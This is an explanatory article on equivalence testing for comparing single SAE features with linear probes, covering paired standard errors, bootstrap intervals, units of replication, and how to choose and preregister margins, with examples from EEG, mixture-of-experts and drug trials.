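The feature is right on 90 texts and the probe on 88. The 84 texts that both get right and the 6 that both get wrong cancel out of the comparison, so the gap is (6 − 4)/100 = 0.02. If b items go only to the feature and c only to the probe, out of n items, the standard error is

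SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is √9.96/100 = 0.032. The 90% interval is 0.02 ± 0.052, or about −0.03 to +0.07. With a margin of 0.03, the result is inconclusive. It even fails a non-inferiority test, though narrowly, because the lower end is −0.032.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this to language models and their compressed copies. When the true gap is zero, the standard deviation per item is the square root of the disagreement rate, regardless of how hard the test is. The unpaired standard error depends on the accuracies instead, and would be 0.044 for the table above. If both readouts were right half the time but still disagreed on ten texts, the unpaired standard error would rise to 0.071, while the paired one would stay at 0.032.

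A comparison benefits from pairing only if both conditions use the same items, not just items of the same kind. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models solve logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of ten percentage points. The same program and settings generated the puzzles in both languages, but only three of the eight puzzle types used the same underlying puzzles in both, so only those three allowed an item-by-item comparison.

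### Why McNemar's test is not enough

McNemar's test is the standard significance test for such tables. It tests whether the items that only one readout gets right split evenly between the two. For a 6 to 4 split, the exact p-value is 0.75, because ten tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about three times out of four.

This test has no margin, and its result doesn't depend on how many items the readouts agreed on. The same p-value can therefore accompany completely different evidence about equivalence:

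| Items | Only feature right | Only probe right | McNemar p | Gap (90% interval) | Equivalent within 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 0.75 | +0.02 (−0.032 to +0.072) | no |
| 10,000 | 6 | 4 | 0.75 | +0.0002 (−0.0003 to +0.0007) | yes |
| 10,000 | 600 | 400 | under 0.001 | +0.02 (+0.015 to +0.025) | yes |

In the middle row, the readouts agree on all but ten of 10,000 texts, which is very strong evidence that their accuracies match. McNemar's test can't distinguish this case from the first row. In the bottom row, the test correctly finds a highly significant difference, even though that difference is well inside the equivalence margin.

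The simple interval used so far becomes unreliable when there are few disagreements. If two readouts agree on all 100 texts, b and c are both zero. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, even though the two could still disagree on other texts.

A score interval avoids this. Tango proposed one for paired proportions in 1998, which tests each possible gap. To test a gap of 0.05, for example, it finds the best-fitting disagreement rates that differ by 0.05 and calculates the standard error from those instead of the observed rates. The 90% interval includes the tested gap if the observed gap is within 1.645 standard errors of it. For the 6 to 4 split, this gives −0.036 to +0.078, slightly wider than the simple interval. For 100 texts with no disagreements, it gives −0.026 to +0.026, so the pair would pass at a margin of 0.03 but not at 0.02. *Tests for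 equivalence or non-inferiority for paired binary data* (2001) examines equivalence tests for medical diagnostic procedures, with the standard error estimated in the same two ways.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formulas with repeated sampling from the test set itself. It is useful for measures that have no convenient variance formula, such as F1 or an average over several tasks. Su and colleagues used DeLong for AUC and the bootstrap for F1 and recall. For two readouts on n test items, the procedure is:

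1. Draw n items at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate both readouts' scores on these same items, and take the gap.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Sort the gaps and read off the 5th and 95th percentiles. These are the ends of the 90% interval.

Both readouts must use the same draw in each round. If each has its own draw, the calculation becomes unpaired and the interval widens. *pROC*, a software package for comparing AUCs, makes 2,000 draws by default and samples positives and negatives separately, so every draw has the same number of each as the original test set. This matters when positives are rare, because AUC is undefined for a draw without positives.

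Researchers who use bootstrap software should check the confidence level of the interval it reports, because the 90% level that TOST requires applies to bootstrap percentile intervals too, as Knopov and Shvai point out. A bootstrap p-value can also mislead, because the usual kind tests for a difference. Su and colleagues, for example, count how many resampled gaps fall on either side of zero. To test for equivalence, one would instead calculate the share of gaps at or below −m and the share at or above +m, and report the larger as the p-value.

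The 90% interval also shows how large the margin would have to be for the pair to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports this number for its main null results, using 20,000 draws. For one estimate of 0.214 standard deviations, the data could exclude effects of 0.344 or more. The paper calls such numbers exclusion bounds and does not claim equivalence from them, because they were computed from the data, not fixed beforehand as the smallest effect that matters. In the tied example above, the bound is 0.033, which is worth reporting whatever margin the researcher chose.

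A bootstrap over items, like the DeLong method, treats the two readouts as fixed, so it doesn't account for how the gap between them might change if someone retrained the probe. Carmichael took the standard error from the spread of the gap across ten language models, which suits a claim about models in general rather than about one pair of probes.

### Perfect and nearly perfect readouts

On an easy task, such as telling French text from English, a probe may rank every positive above every negative, which makes every placement value 1 and the estimated variance of the AUC zero. If the single feature also ranks them perfectly, the gap and its standard error are both zero, so computing L and U requires dividing by zero. Software that doesn't check for this will report an interval from 0 to 0, which lies inside any margin. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample of a perfectly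 ranked test set is also perfectly ranked.

These intervals are wrong because a finite test set can miss a readout's failures. For example, a probe might have a true AUC of 1, while a feature ranks texts perfectly except for 3% of positives, which it scores below every negative. The feature's true AUC is 0.97, so the true gap equals a margin of 0.03. A test set with 50 positives has a 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, chance of including none of the failures. When this happens, both readouts look perfect and an analyst using the zero-width interval declares equivalence. The rate of false equivalence is therefore 22%, when TOST is supposed to keep it to 5%.

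Reversing the calculation gives a bound. If a feature fails in this way on 5.8% of positives, a sample of 50 positives has a 5% chance of including no failures. A perfect score on 50 positives therefore can't rule out a true AUC as low as about 0.94, so the test set is too easy or too small to establish equivalence within 0.03.

The standard error becomes unreliable even before either readout is perfect. If the feature misranks just one of the 50 positives, placing it below all the negatives, its AUC is 0.98 and its standard error is 0.02. That standard error comes entirely from one text, and with so few informative items, the DeLong variance estimate is itself very uncertain. Li, Liao and Liu's *On the exact interval estimation for the difference in paired areas* (2008) describes the usual intervals for paired AUCs as asymptotic, meaning that their stated accuracy holds only as samples become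 large, and develops an alternative that doesn't depend on large samples. Zhao and Li's version of it assumes normally distributed scores, which rules out using it for a latent that is zero on most texts.

When both readouts are nearly perfect, the score interval still works for accuracy. For AUC, it is safer to add harder test items, such as texts that mix French and English, until both readouts make enough mistakes to compare.

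## Should the test count test items, training runs, datasets or models?

The size of a standard error depends on what would be new if someone repeated the study. The DeLong method assumes that only the test items would be new. That suits a claim about two finished readouts, such as a particular latent and a particular set of probe weights. Papers usually claim more, for example that single features match linear probes as a method. To test such a claim, the repetition would also need new training data, and perhaps new tasks or another language model.

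| New in each repetition | Claim that the interval supports |
|---|---|
| Test items | This latent and this fitted probe perform alike on texts of this kind |
| Training sample or random seed | Picking a latent works as well as fitting a probe on this task |
| Tasks or datasets | The two methods perform alike on average over tasks like these |
| Language models | The two methods perform alike on average over models like these |

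The sample size is the number of experimental units, which is what statisticians call the things that vary. A study that tests one trained pair of readouts on 10,000 items has 10,000 units for a claim about that pair, but only one for a claim about the two methods. A standard error can't be estimated from one unit because a single unit has no spread.

### What changes when someone refits a probe

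A neural network's random seed sets its starting weights and the order of its training examples, so two seeds usually give two different networks. A regularised logistic regression, a common linear probe, minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. For given training data, exactly one set of weights achieves that minimum, so every seed gives the same probe if the fitting runs to the end. Johny and Sankoorikal found that such a probe scored identically in runs labelled with different seeds, and they treated those runs as one shared baseline instead of independent replicates. When they trained linear probes for only ten passes through the data, the scores varied, with a standard error of 0.4 AUC points over five seeds for one network.

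Fitting a logistic probe to convergence with five seeds would give a between-run variance of zero, which would make almost any comparison look precise. The variation that matters comes from the training sample. To measure it, a researcher can draw several training samples, then refit the probe and reselect the single feature on each, since a different sample may favour a different latent.

The SAE is also the product of a training run. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with an ordinary SAE and one trained to preserve what linear readouts can recover from the activations. The modified SAE distorted the readouts' predictions less in all three pairs, by 10.6% to 11.4%. Deshpande computes intervals by resampling test data for each trained pair, and uses the three pairs only to check that the result repeats, not to generalise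 to all possible training runs. Researchers can test a claim about one published SAE without retraining it, but they need several SAEs to support a claim about SAE latents in general.

Knopov and Shvai say that, in general, a run must include every random stage that the compared methods repeat. One of their data sources has 125 language models, made by fine-tuning each of 25 pretrained models with five seeds. They use only one of the five models from each pretrained model, because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model aren't independent.

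### Between-run and item-level variance

Knopov and Shvai separate the two sources of uncertainty with a simple model. Let μ be a method's average AUC over all possible training runs. One run has a true AUC of μ + a, where a is that run's deviation and has variance σ². The AUC measured on a finite test set differs again from the run's true AUC, with an item-level variance v that the DeLong method estimates. If every run has its own fresh test items, the variances add:

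Var(measured AUC of one run) = σ² + v

For the gap between the averages of n runs of method A and n runs of method B,

Var(gap) = (σ²_A + v_A) / n + (σ²_B + v_B) / n

A larger test set reduces only v. Suppose a probe has an average AUC of 0.90 and a between-run standard deviation of 0.01. With normally distributed scores, v is about 0.0009 for 50 positives and 50 negatives, and it falls in inverse proportion to the size of the test set.

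| Items per class | Between-run variance | Item-level variance | Standard deviation of one run's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.032 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.014 |
| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000009 | 0.010 |

With 50 items per class, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the items. Beyond about 5,000 per class, only more training runs will narrow the interval. Under this model, the sample variance of the measured AUCs estimates σ² + v, so a researcher can use the per-run AUCs in a t-based TOST without estimating σ² and v separately.

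Accuracy can vary much more between runs on some tasks than on others, even with the same training recipe. For 25 runs of the language model BERT, Knopov and Shvai report a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.002 on one set of sentence pairs, 0.005 on film reviews and 0.061 on another set of sentence pairs, where training is unstable. These runs retrained the whole network. A linear probe fitted to thousands of texts should vary much less, though one fitted to 50 texts may not.

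If both readouts use the same training sample in each run, it is better to compute the gap between them within each run and use the spread of those gaps. An unlucky sample often hurts both readouts, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared part of that effect. Sharing only a seed number may not help. In two of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons between image classifiers, the accuracies of same-seed pairs had correlations of −0.23 and −0.44, so pairing widened the intervals slightly. With ten pairs in each comparison, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

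### One test set for every run

The formula σ² + v assumes a separate test set for each run, but researchers almost always score every run on the same one. The spread between runs then measures how much retraining changes the gap on those particular items. The gap is biased if the test set happens to suit one method more than the other, but not if it is equally easy for both. For example, a single feature may miss most texts in which the concept appears only by implication. If the test set has few such texts, every run will overstate the feature's performance by about the same amount, so adding runs won't reveal the bias.

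Running TOST on the per-run AUCs from a shared test set can show that probes perform equivalently on that test set. Knopov and Shvai consider this the usual aim of a benchmark comparison. To extend the claim to other items of the same kind, the analysis must also account for item-level uncertainty, by resampling items or drawing new ones for each run. Claims about other kinds of text require other datasets.

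Adding v to the spread observed on a shared test set would be wrong if the claim concerns only that test set. On the 872 film reviews, the item-level variance was 3.6 times the variance observed between runs. The runs agreed closely (all 25 classified the same 82% of the reviews correctly), so their accuracies varied far less than they would have if each run had been tested on new reviews.

### Intervals that ignore retraining

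A common approach is to train each method once, resample the test items and report the resulting interval as evidence about the methods. Knopov and Shvai simulated this approach with two methods that had the same average AUC of 0.6. They scored every run on the same 2,000 positives and 2,000 negatives, and built nominal 95% intervals by resampling items with the trained runs held fixed.

When the between-run standard deviation was 0.01, about 53% of these intervals contained the true gap. Coverage was as poor with twelve runs per method as with two, because averaging over more runs shrank both the error and the interval.

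In equivalence testing, a standard error that is too small makes false findings of equivalence more likely. Assuming normal errors, a 95% interval with 53% coverage has a standard error 2.7 times too small. If the true gap equals the margin, a TOST with that standard error will declare equivalence in up to 27% of studies, instead of the intended 5%.

Knopov and Shvai also tested a two-level bootstrap. Each round draws runs with replacement within each method, then draws one set of items for all the selected runs. With the same between-run spread, its 95% intervals covered the true gap 84% of the time with two runs per method, and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight. With a spread of 0.002, the intervals were too wide, covering the true gap at least 98% of the time.

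Two runs per method are too few for the bootstrap. If item-level noise is negligible, the bootstrap interval runs from the smallest to the largest signed gap between a run of A and a run of B, so it contains zero only if the two methods' score ranges overlap. If the methods are identical, the four scores are equally likely to fall in any of six orders: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA or BBAA. The ranges don't overlap in AABB and BBAA, so the interval covers the true gap of zero two times in three. Knopov and Shvai recommend a t-interval on the per-run scores when there are three runs or fewer.

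### Items that come in groups

Test sets for probes often break the assumption that items are independent, because ten prompts may be paraphrases of one question, or thousands of tokens may come from a few dozen texts. If a probe gets one paraphrase wrong, it will probably get the others wrong too.

For groups of equal size, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × r

where k is the number of items per group and r is the correlation between two items in the same group. For the gap in accuracy, the relevant correlation is that of the per-item differences between the two readouts. Take 1,000 tokens from 50 texts, 20 from each, with a correlation of 0.3. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the tokens carry as much information as 149 independent ones, and the correct standard error is 2.6 times the usual one. Probes that read only the last token of each prompt, as in the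 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, avoid the problem with tokens but can still have it with paraphrases or prompts made from one template.

The simplest remedy is to resample whole groups, so that each bootstrap draw includes either all of a text's tokens or none of them. Clustered standard errors are a formula for the same purpose, and Knopov and Shvai credit Miller (2024) with bringing them to language-model evaluation. Each group should also stay entirely in the training set or the test set, since otherwise the probe will be trained on near-copies of its test items.

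In medical imaging, test items can far outnumber independent units. *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers on 6,423 test frames from seven videos, recorded by cameras that patients had swallowed. The best model raised the AUC by 0.044, which was 26.4 standard errors from zero in a paired DeLong test. The standard DeLong calculation treats every frame as independent, although neighbouring frames of a video can be nearly identical. Yang and colleagues also checked patient by patient and found an improvement in all six patients they analysed. If each patient had been equally likely to improve or get worse, six results in the same direction would occur one time in 32. That is decent evidence of an improvement, but much weaker than 26 standard errors would suggest.

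### Training sets that overlap

When data are limited, researchers often use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. This produces five performance gaps, but any two training sets share three of their four parts. The gaps therefore tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the spread among them doesn't reflect the error they share.

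Suppose each of k gaps has variance V and any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is V × [r + (1 − r)/k], but their sample variance s² estimates only V × (1 − r). Dividing the first expression by the second gives

Var(average gap) = s² × [1/k + r/(1 − r)]

r can't be estimated from the folds alone. Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003 to set it to the share of the data used for testing, which makes r/(1 − r) the ratio of test size to training size. With five folds that ratio is 1/4, so the bracket is 0.45 instead of 0.20 and the standard error is 50% larger. Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits shrinks 1/k but not r/(1 − r), so the interval can't become arbitrarily narrow. This value of r is a rough guess, but leaving out the correction means assuming that r is zero.

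### Patients, seeds and folds in the CHB-MIT study

Johny and Sankoorikal had to deal with seeds, patients and overlapping folds in the same study. They were checking an earlier paper's report that adaptation (extra training on the target recordings) produced large gains in two EEG networks, BIOT and CBraMod. They traced these gains mainly to two settings in the released code. By default, adaptation started from random weights while the baseline used pretrained ones, and CBraMod's probe read the wrong layer with random noise switched on.

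The earlier paper had tested on two patients from CHB-MIT, a public collection of recordings from Boston. On those patients, a BIOT network that started from random weights beat the pretrained one by 35.8 points of AUC, with a 95% interval over five seeds from 33.0 to 38.5. Johny and Sankoorikal then rotated the patients through five test groups and corrected the labels, and the average advantage fell to 0.2 points, with an interval from −16.8 to +17.1. Most of the drop came from the change of patients, since the advantage also disappeared when they rotated the patients but kept the original labels. All five seeds had used the same two patients, so the spread across seeds could not show how the result would vary with other patients.

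Johny and Sankoorikal's main analysis used five rotations of patients in CHB-MIT and five in Siena, an Italian dataset with 14 patients. Each CHB-MIT test group had four or five patients, and two recordings of the same girl always stayed in the same group. They ran three seeds per rotation, averaged the results, and treated the five rotation averages as the observations. For the probe on unadapted BIOT, this gave a standard error of 7.9 points for the mean AUC. Counting all fifteen runs as independent would have given 4.2. They also applied Nadeau and Bengio's correction, which widened the intervals by about 65%.

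They sorted the results into three categories:

- **Gain.** The ordinary 95% interval excludes zero and the average gain exceeds three points.
- **Equivalent.** The comparison passes TOST at the 5% level with a margin of three points.
- **Not resolved.** Neither criterion is met.

"Not resolved" covers more than "inconclusive" does in Lakens's scheme, because it can include a detectable gain that averages less than three points.

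A fair comparison also required tuning both networks' probes. With a fixed training recipe, adaptation appeared to raise BIOT's AUC on Siena by 9.2 points. The gain was only 1.7 points after Johny and Sankoorikal tuned the adapted and unadapted networks' probes with the same search over 30 settings. The table shows the average gain from adaptation, in AUC points, for all 18 comparisons after tuning. "Standardized" means that they rescaled the activations before fitting the probe, and "rescaled input" refers to the scaling of the recordings used in BIOT's pretraining.

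| Patients | BIOT, raw | BIOT, standardized | CBraMod, raw | CBraMod, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two test patients | +0.9, equivalent | −0.5, not resolved | −1.1, equivalent | +0.1, equivalent |
| Same two, rescaled input | +0.6, equivalent | +5.7, not resolved | not run | not run |
| CHB-MIT rotations | −0.5, equivalent | +0.3, equivalent | +0.3, not resolved | +0.1, equivalent |
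| Siena rotations | +1.7, not resolved | +1.7, not resolved | 0.0, equivalent | +0.3, equivalent |
| Siena rotations, filtered | −0.1, equivalent | +1.3, not resolved | +0.1, equivalent | −0.1, equivalent |

No comparison met the criterion for a gain. Twelve showed equivalence, down from 14 before the correction for overlapping folds. The correction removed BIOT's two comparisons on Siena. For the raw activations there, the ordinary 90% interval runs from about +0.5 to +2.9 points, just inside the margin, and the corrected interval runs from about −0.4 to +3.8.

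The verdict depends on the width of the confidence interval as well as the average gain. In the CHB-MIT rotations, the average gain was +0.3 with both BIOT and CBraMod. The corrected 95% interval for BIOT was −1.3 to +1.8, which was narrow enough to establish equivalence, but the CBraMod result was unresolved because its interval ran from −11.1 to +11.8.

Four of the twelve equivalences come from the original two patients, where the intervals reflect only variation between seeds. These four show that rerunning adaptation would probably give a similar result for those two people, a much narrower claim than the other eight equivalences support. The 18 comparisons also share patients and networks, so they aren't independent. To check probe training, Johny and Sankoorikal fitted logistic probes to convergence in two of the BIOT settings. This added eight comparisons, some of them between adaptation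 on real EEG and adaptation on random noise. Five of the eight showed equivalence, three were unresolved, and none showed an improvement.

The equivalence analysis was retrospective. Johny and Sankoorikal wrote the protocol for the tuned probes before running them, but after seeing the results of the fixed recipe. They describe their three-point margin as an analysis threshold with no clinical validation. The number of equivalences would fall from twelve to six with a two-point margin, and to two with a one-point margin, so the intervals are more informative than the count.

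### Averages over tasks and models

For a claim about tasks in general, each task contributes one gap, and the standard error comes from the spread of those gaps. Suppose a single feature trails a linear probe by 0.005 of AUC on average over 20 tasks, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error is 0.03/√20 = 0.0067, and the 90% interval runs from −0.017 to +0.007, so the two methods are equivalent on average with a margin of 0.02. Yet if the gaps are normally distributed and measured without error, about half of all tasks have a gap larger than 0.02 in either direction, so the average is little help in choosing a readout for one particular task.

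The averages in Knopov and Shvai's image-model comparison were close, but the gaps on the five test sets were quite different. Two of them, +0.028 and −0.012, fell outside the margin of ±0.01 in opposite directions. These are estimates from two runs per method, but they show why equivalence on average doesn't establish equivalence on each test set.

For a claim about models in general, as in Carmichael's comparison across ten of them, the calculation is the same but uses one gap per model. Models can also come in groups. Five sizes of one model family share an architecture and usually much of their training data, so a quirk of the family could affect all five gaps. Ten models from two families may therefore be closer to two independent observations than to ten. A paper that tests only one family can still establish equivalence if it limits the claim to that family.

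## How large a difference should be allowed, and when must that be fixed?

A small change in the margin can reverse the result of an equivalence test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared five versions of a language model built from many small subnetworks, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and the versions differed mainly in how the router did this. The paper measured each version's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. With a margin of 0.03, all ten pairs of versions passed TOST.

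With a margin of 0.02, many of the pairs would have failed. The largest observed difference was 0.023, so that pair could not have passed. One can estimate the other differences from the perplexities of the main runs, since the difference in loss between two runs is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their perplexities. Four pairs differ by about 0.005 or less, and the other six by about 0.014 or more. A typical interval extended 0.008 to either side of the estimate, so the four close pairs would pass and most or all of the other six would fail. The five versions would then split into a group of three with perplexities near 34.0 and a group of two near 34.6, rather than all being interchangeable.

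A margin also applies to only one measure. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested three of the versions on three multiple-choice benchmarks with a margin of two percentage points of accuracy, and only one of the nine comparisons passed. The version with the best perplexity had the lowest accuracy on two of the benchmarks. All the models scored near chance, so these results are weak evidence about their quality, but they show why equivalence in loss doesn't establish equivalence in accuracy.

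### What a drop in AUC costs

How lenient an AUC margin of 0.03 or 0.05 is depends on the starting score. If a linear probe scores 0.62, its advantage over chance is only 0.12. A feature that scores 0.57 has lost 42% of that advantage, yet it is right at the limit of equivalence with a margin of 0.05.

The table compares three drops in AUC. A readout with an AUC of 0.99 misranks 1% of positive-negative pairs, so a drop to 0.96 quadruples the number of misranked pairs. The last column assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, and that the threshold gives a false positive rate of 1%.

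| AUC of reference → candidate | Advantage over chance lost | Increase in misranked pairs | Positives detected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 → 0.57 | 42% | 13% | 29 → 19 |
| 0.75 → 0.72 | 12% | 12% | 85 → 67 |
| 0.99 → 0.96 | 6% | 300% | 833 → 559 |

The drop from 0.99 is the smallest of the three relative to the advantage over chance, but it matters by far the most to someone who uses the probe to catch harmful prompts. A researcher who wants to know whether a concept is present in the activations at all may care more about the drop from 0.62. Researchers therefore have to decide the purpose of the comparison before they set the allowed difference.

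### Grounds for a margin

The most direct way to set a margin is to ask how many detections a user would give up. Suppose a team's probe catches 833 of every 1,000 harmful prompts, as in the last row, and the team would accept 50 more misses to get a feature it can inspect. Under the same assumptions, the feature would need an AUC of about 0.986, so the margin is only 0.004. It would be simpler to test the detection rate at the team's own threshold, with a margin of five percentage points, because AUC also averages over thresholds the team would never use.

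When no one has a particular use in mind, a researcher can require the feature to keep some share of the reference's advantage over chance. If it must keep a share f, the margin is

m = (1 − f) × (reference's AUC − 0.5).

This rule is strict for weak references and too lenient for strong ones. A limit on misranked pairs has the opposite fault, so it makes sense to calculate both margins and use the smaller one. The 90% and 25% below are only examples.

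| Reference's AUC | Margin for keeping 90% of the advantage | Margin for at most 25% more misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | **0.012** | 0.095 |
| 0.75 | **0.025** | 0.063 |
| 0.90 | 0.040 | **0.025** |
| 0.99 | 0.049 | **0.0025** |

The reference's AUC is itself an estimate, and inserting it into the formula would make the margin depend on the data. Researchers can avoid this by fixing f in advance and testing whether the following quantity is above zero:

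T = (candidate's AUC − 0.5) − f × (reference's AUC − 0.5)

The variance of T is Var(candidate) + f² × Var(reference) − 2f × Cov, and the DeLong method estimates all three terms. In the earlier example, a feature and a probe both scored 0.90 on 50 positives and 50 negatives, with a variance of 0.00103 each and a correlation of 0.8. With f = 0.9, T is 0.04 and its standard error is 0.0195. The one-sided p-value is 0.02, so the feature keeps at least 90% of the probe's advantage.

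Chance is often too low a baseline for setting the margin. If a classifier that only counts words reaches 0.87 and the probe reaches 0.90, then with a margin of 0.05 and enough data, the test would find them equivalent. The margin should be smaller than the reference's lead over any simple method that the paper regards as inferior. Ternovtsii and Bilak used a comparison of this kind as a control. A standard linear router had a loss 0.033 lower than their best version, just outside the margin of 0.03.

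That linear router also had 5.3 times as many parameters. When they enlarged one of their own routers to match, the difference in loss shrank to about 0.011 in single runs. They still conclude that the type of router affects quality more than the routing pattern does. Both effects are negligible by the 0.03 standard. A paper that adopts a margin should apply it to all its comparisons of the same kind.

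They also justified 0.03 by noise, since two runs of one version with different seeds differed by 0.013. Variation between training runs is a reasonable benchmark for someone who will train a probe only once, but it averages out over many runs, while a real difference between methods does not. It also depends on the method. Three runs of another version had perplexities of 34.62, 34.67 and 34.67, a range of only about 0.001 in loss. Noise from a small test set is a worse basis for a margin, because it is a property of the study that users of the probe will not experience.

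Margins are also commonly justified by convention. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes condensing conversations between experts and AI systems into a few standard fields, such as the question, the recommendation and the reasons for it. The planned test is whether a classifier given only these fields can identify problematic answers nearly as well as one given the whole conversation. The non-inferiority margin is 0.05 of AUC, which Tempest-Walters describes as within the range for studies of diagnostic accuracy. A convention from another field is weak support by itself, since those studies may have had different references and different stakes. Tempest-Walters also argues that a drop from 0.80 to 0.75 is tolerable because structured records are easier to audit. This is a better argument because readers can judge whether easier auditing is worth losing a sixth of the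 advantage over chance.

### Why the sample size cannot justify the margin

Tempest-Walters adds that a tighter margin would require far more data. Limited resources are a good reason to run a smaller study and make a weaker claim, but they can't make a difference negligible. Deriving the margin only from what the sample can detect is circular, because a noisier study then gets a wider margin.

Suppose researchers choose the margin that gives them an 80% chance of declaring equivalence when the true gap is zero. For TOST with a known standard error, this margin is 2.93 standard errors. The table shows what happens to two readouts with a true gap of 0.03.

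| Standard error | Margin | Chance of passing if the true gap is 0 | Chance of passing if the true gap is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.02 | 0.059 | 80% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 0.146 | 80% | 72% |

If researchers widen the margin to suit the data they have, the studies with the least data become the most likely to report equivalence. Equivalence tests are meant to avoid this problem, which also makes "no significant difference" useless as evidence of equality. Researchers should first choose the margin based on how large a difference would matter, then work out how much data the test needs, and drop the claim of equivalence if they can't collect that much.

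### Margins in recent studies

The largest AUC margin in recent work is ten times the smallest, and researchers rarely derive their margins from the consequences of a difference that size. The table also includes Ternovtsii and Bilak's margin, which applies to loss, because they explain it in more detail than most.

| Study | Margin | When set | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 0.005 AUC | In advance | None in the main text |
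| Johny and Sankoorikal | 0.03 AUC | After the results | An analysis threshold, without clinical validation |
| Tempest-Walters | 0.05 AUC | In advance, for a study still to be run | Diagnostic convention, benefits for auditing, cost of data |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | 0.03 loss | Justified with the study's own results | Difference between seeds, lead of the linear router |

Knopov and Shvai's comparison of image models used an AUC margin of 0.01, which falls between the margins in the first two rows. Carmichael's margin of 0.03 applies to a correlation, so it isn't directly comparable with any of these.

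Even the smallest margin in the table, 0.005, may not be strict in its context. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten classifiers whose average AUCs, with their main set of input variables, ranged from 0.8395 to 0.8440. That range of 0.0045 is narrower than the margin, so with a very large test set, almost any of the ten would have been non-inferior to all the others, including plain logistic regression. That may be the correct conclusion, since removing two input variables that reveal an existing diagnosis lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, ten times the margin. But the result is evidence that the choice of classifier hardly matters in these data, and gives little reason to prefer the inspectable model for its accuracy.

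### What to fix before seeing the results

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan before anyone sees the results. For an equivalence test, the plan has to contain the margin and the reason for it, but a fixed margin leaves many other ways to reach a favourable verdict. A researcher who fails with AUC could switch to accuracy, drop a difficult dataset, or average over more layers. A plan for comparing a feature with a probe should therefore specify at least the following:

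- **The readouts.** How the researcher will pick the feature, which probe is the reference, and how much tuning each will get.
- **The measure and the claim.** AUC or accuracy, equivalence or non-inferiority, and whether the claim is about each task or about an average.
- **The data.** Which datasets, items and layers count, and what would justify excluding any of them.
- **The unit of replication.** Whether the standard error will come from items, training runs, tasks or models.
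- **The stopping rule.** How many items and runs there will be, and whether an inconclusive result will lead to more.
- **The error rate.** The level of the test, and the correction if one pass among several would be enough.

The stopping rule matters most when researchers keep improving a method until it passes. Tempest-Walters's plan allows revisions of the standard fields after a failed test, which would eventually produce a pass by luck if every test used the same data. The plan therefore limits the number of revisions, restricts them to 80% of the data, and reserves the remaining 20% for one final test. This would also work for someone who keeps trying new SAE latents against one linear probe.

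A plan can change as long as the changes are visible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested how language model judges' scores for research proposals changed when a newer version of the model replaced the old one. The researchers locked the prompts, settings and analysis scripts in six stages, each before the judges produced any scores for that stage. They later logged 17 amendments, each before looking at the results it affected, and labelled every test as confirmatory or exploratory.

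In one part of that study, a quick check of new judges, the authors set the thresholds after seeing the second-stage data. They disclosed this, called the thresholds a proposal, and then applied them unchanged to two later pairs of models. Probe researchers who find a sensible margin only after seeing their results could do the same and test it on new datasets.

### Margins chosen after the results

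Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, begin with an extreme case in which a researcher finds a 90% interval from −0.2 to +0.5 and then sets the margin at 0.51. Any interval would fit within a margin chosen this way, so researchers who did this would declare equivalence in every study.

Switching to a wider margin only when the planned one fails is less blatant, but it can do nearly as much damage. Suppose a feature truly trails a probe by 0.03, the standard error is 0.01, and the researcher plans to use a margin of 0.03. The chance of declaring equivalence is 5%, as it should be. If the researcher is willing to switch to 0.05 whenever 0.03 fails, that chance rises to 64%. The gap is below 0.05, but the paper will say that the feature matches the probe when it doesn't by the researcher's original standard.

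A margin is a problem when it depends on the data. In Campbell and Gustafson's simulations, the error rate rises with the correlation between the margin and the data, and stays at the intended level if they are independent. Whether the results could have influenced the margin therefore matters more than when it was written down. Even a margin suggested by a disinterested reviewer is suspect if the reviewer has read the paper and seen which margins would show equivalence. It is more credible if the reviewer can point to an established standard.

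American drug regulators have accepted a margin applied after a trial failed to show superiority. The manufacturer of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, had planned only to show that a combination including it was better than another treatment. When that failed, a statistician at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the usual margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points on a measure of long-term blood sugar. In the 95% interval, the combination was at most 0.3 points worse, and the regulators accepted non-inferiority. Researchers studying steroids for children with asthma had less basis for their margin. Their trial also aimed to detect a difference and found none. They then used a margin of 0.20 on a symptom score to declare three and five days of treatment equivalent, but acknowledged that they should have defined it beforehand. Interpretability has no standard margin like the one for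 insulins, so probe researchers who choose a margin late are usually closer to the position of the asthma researchers.

Preregistering a margin keeps researchers from fitting it to the data, but the margin can still be too wide. In two large trials, the blood thinner ximelagatran met the target of being no more than two percentage points worse than warfarin at preventing strokes and related events. An FDA advisory committee found that margin too wide, and the agency refused approval, partly because of possible liver damage.

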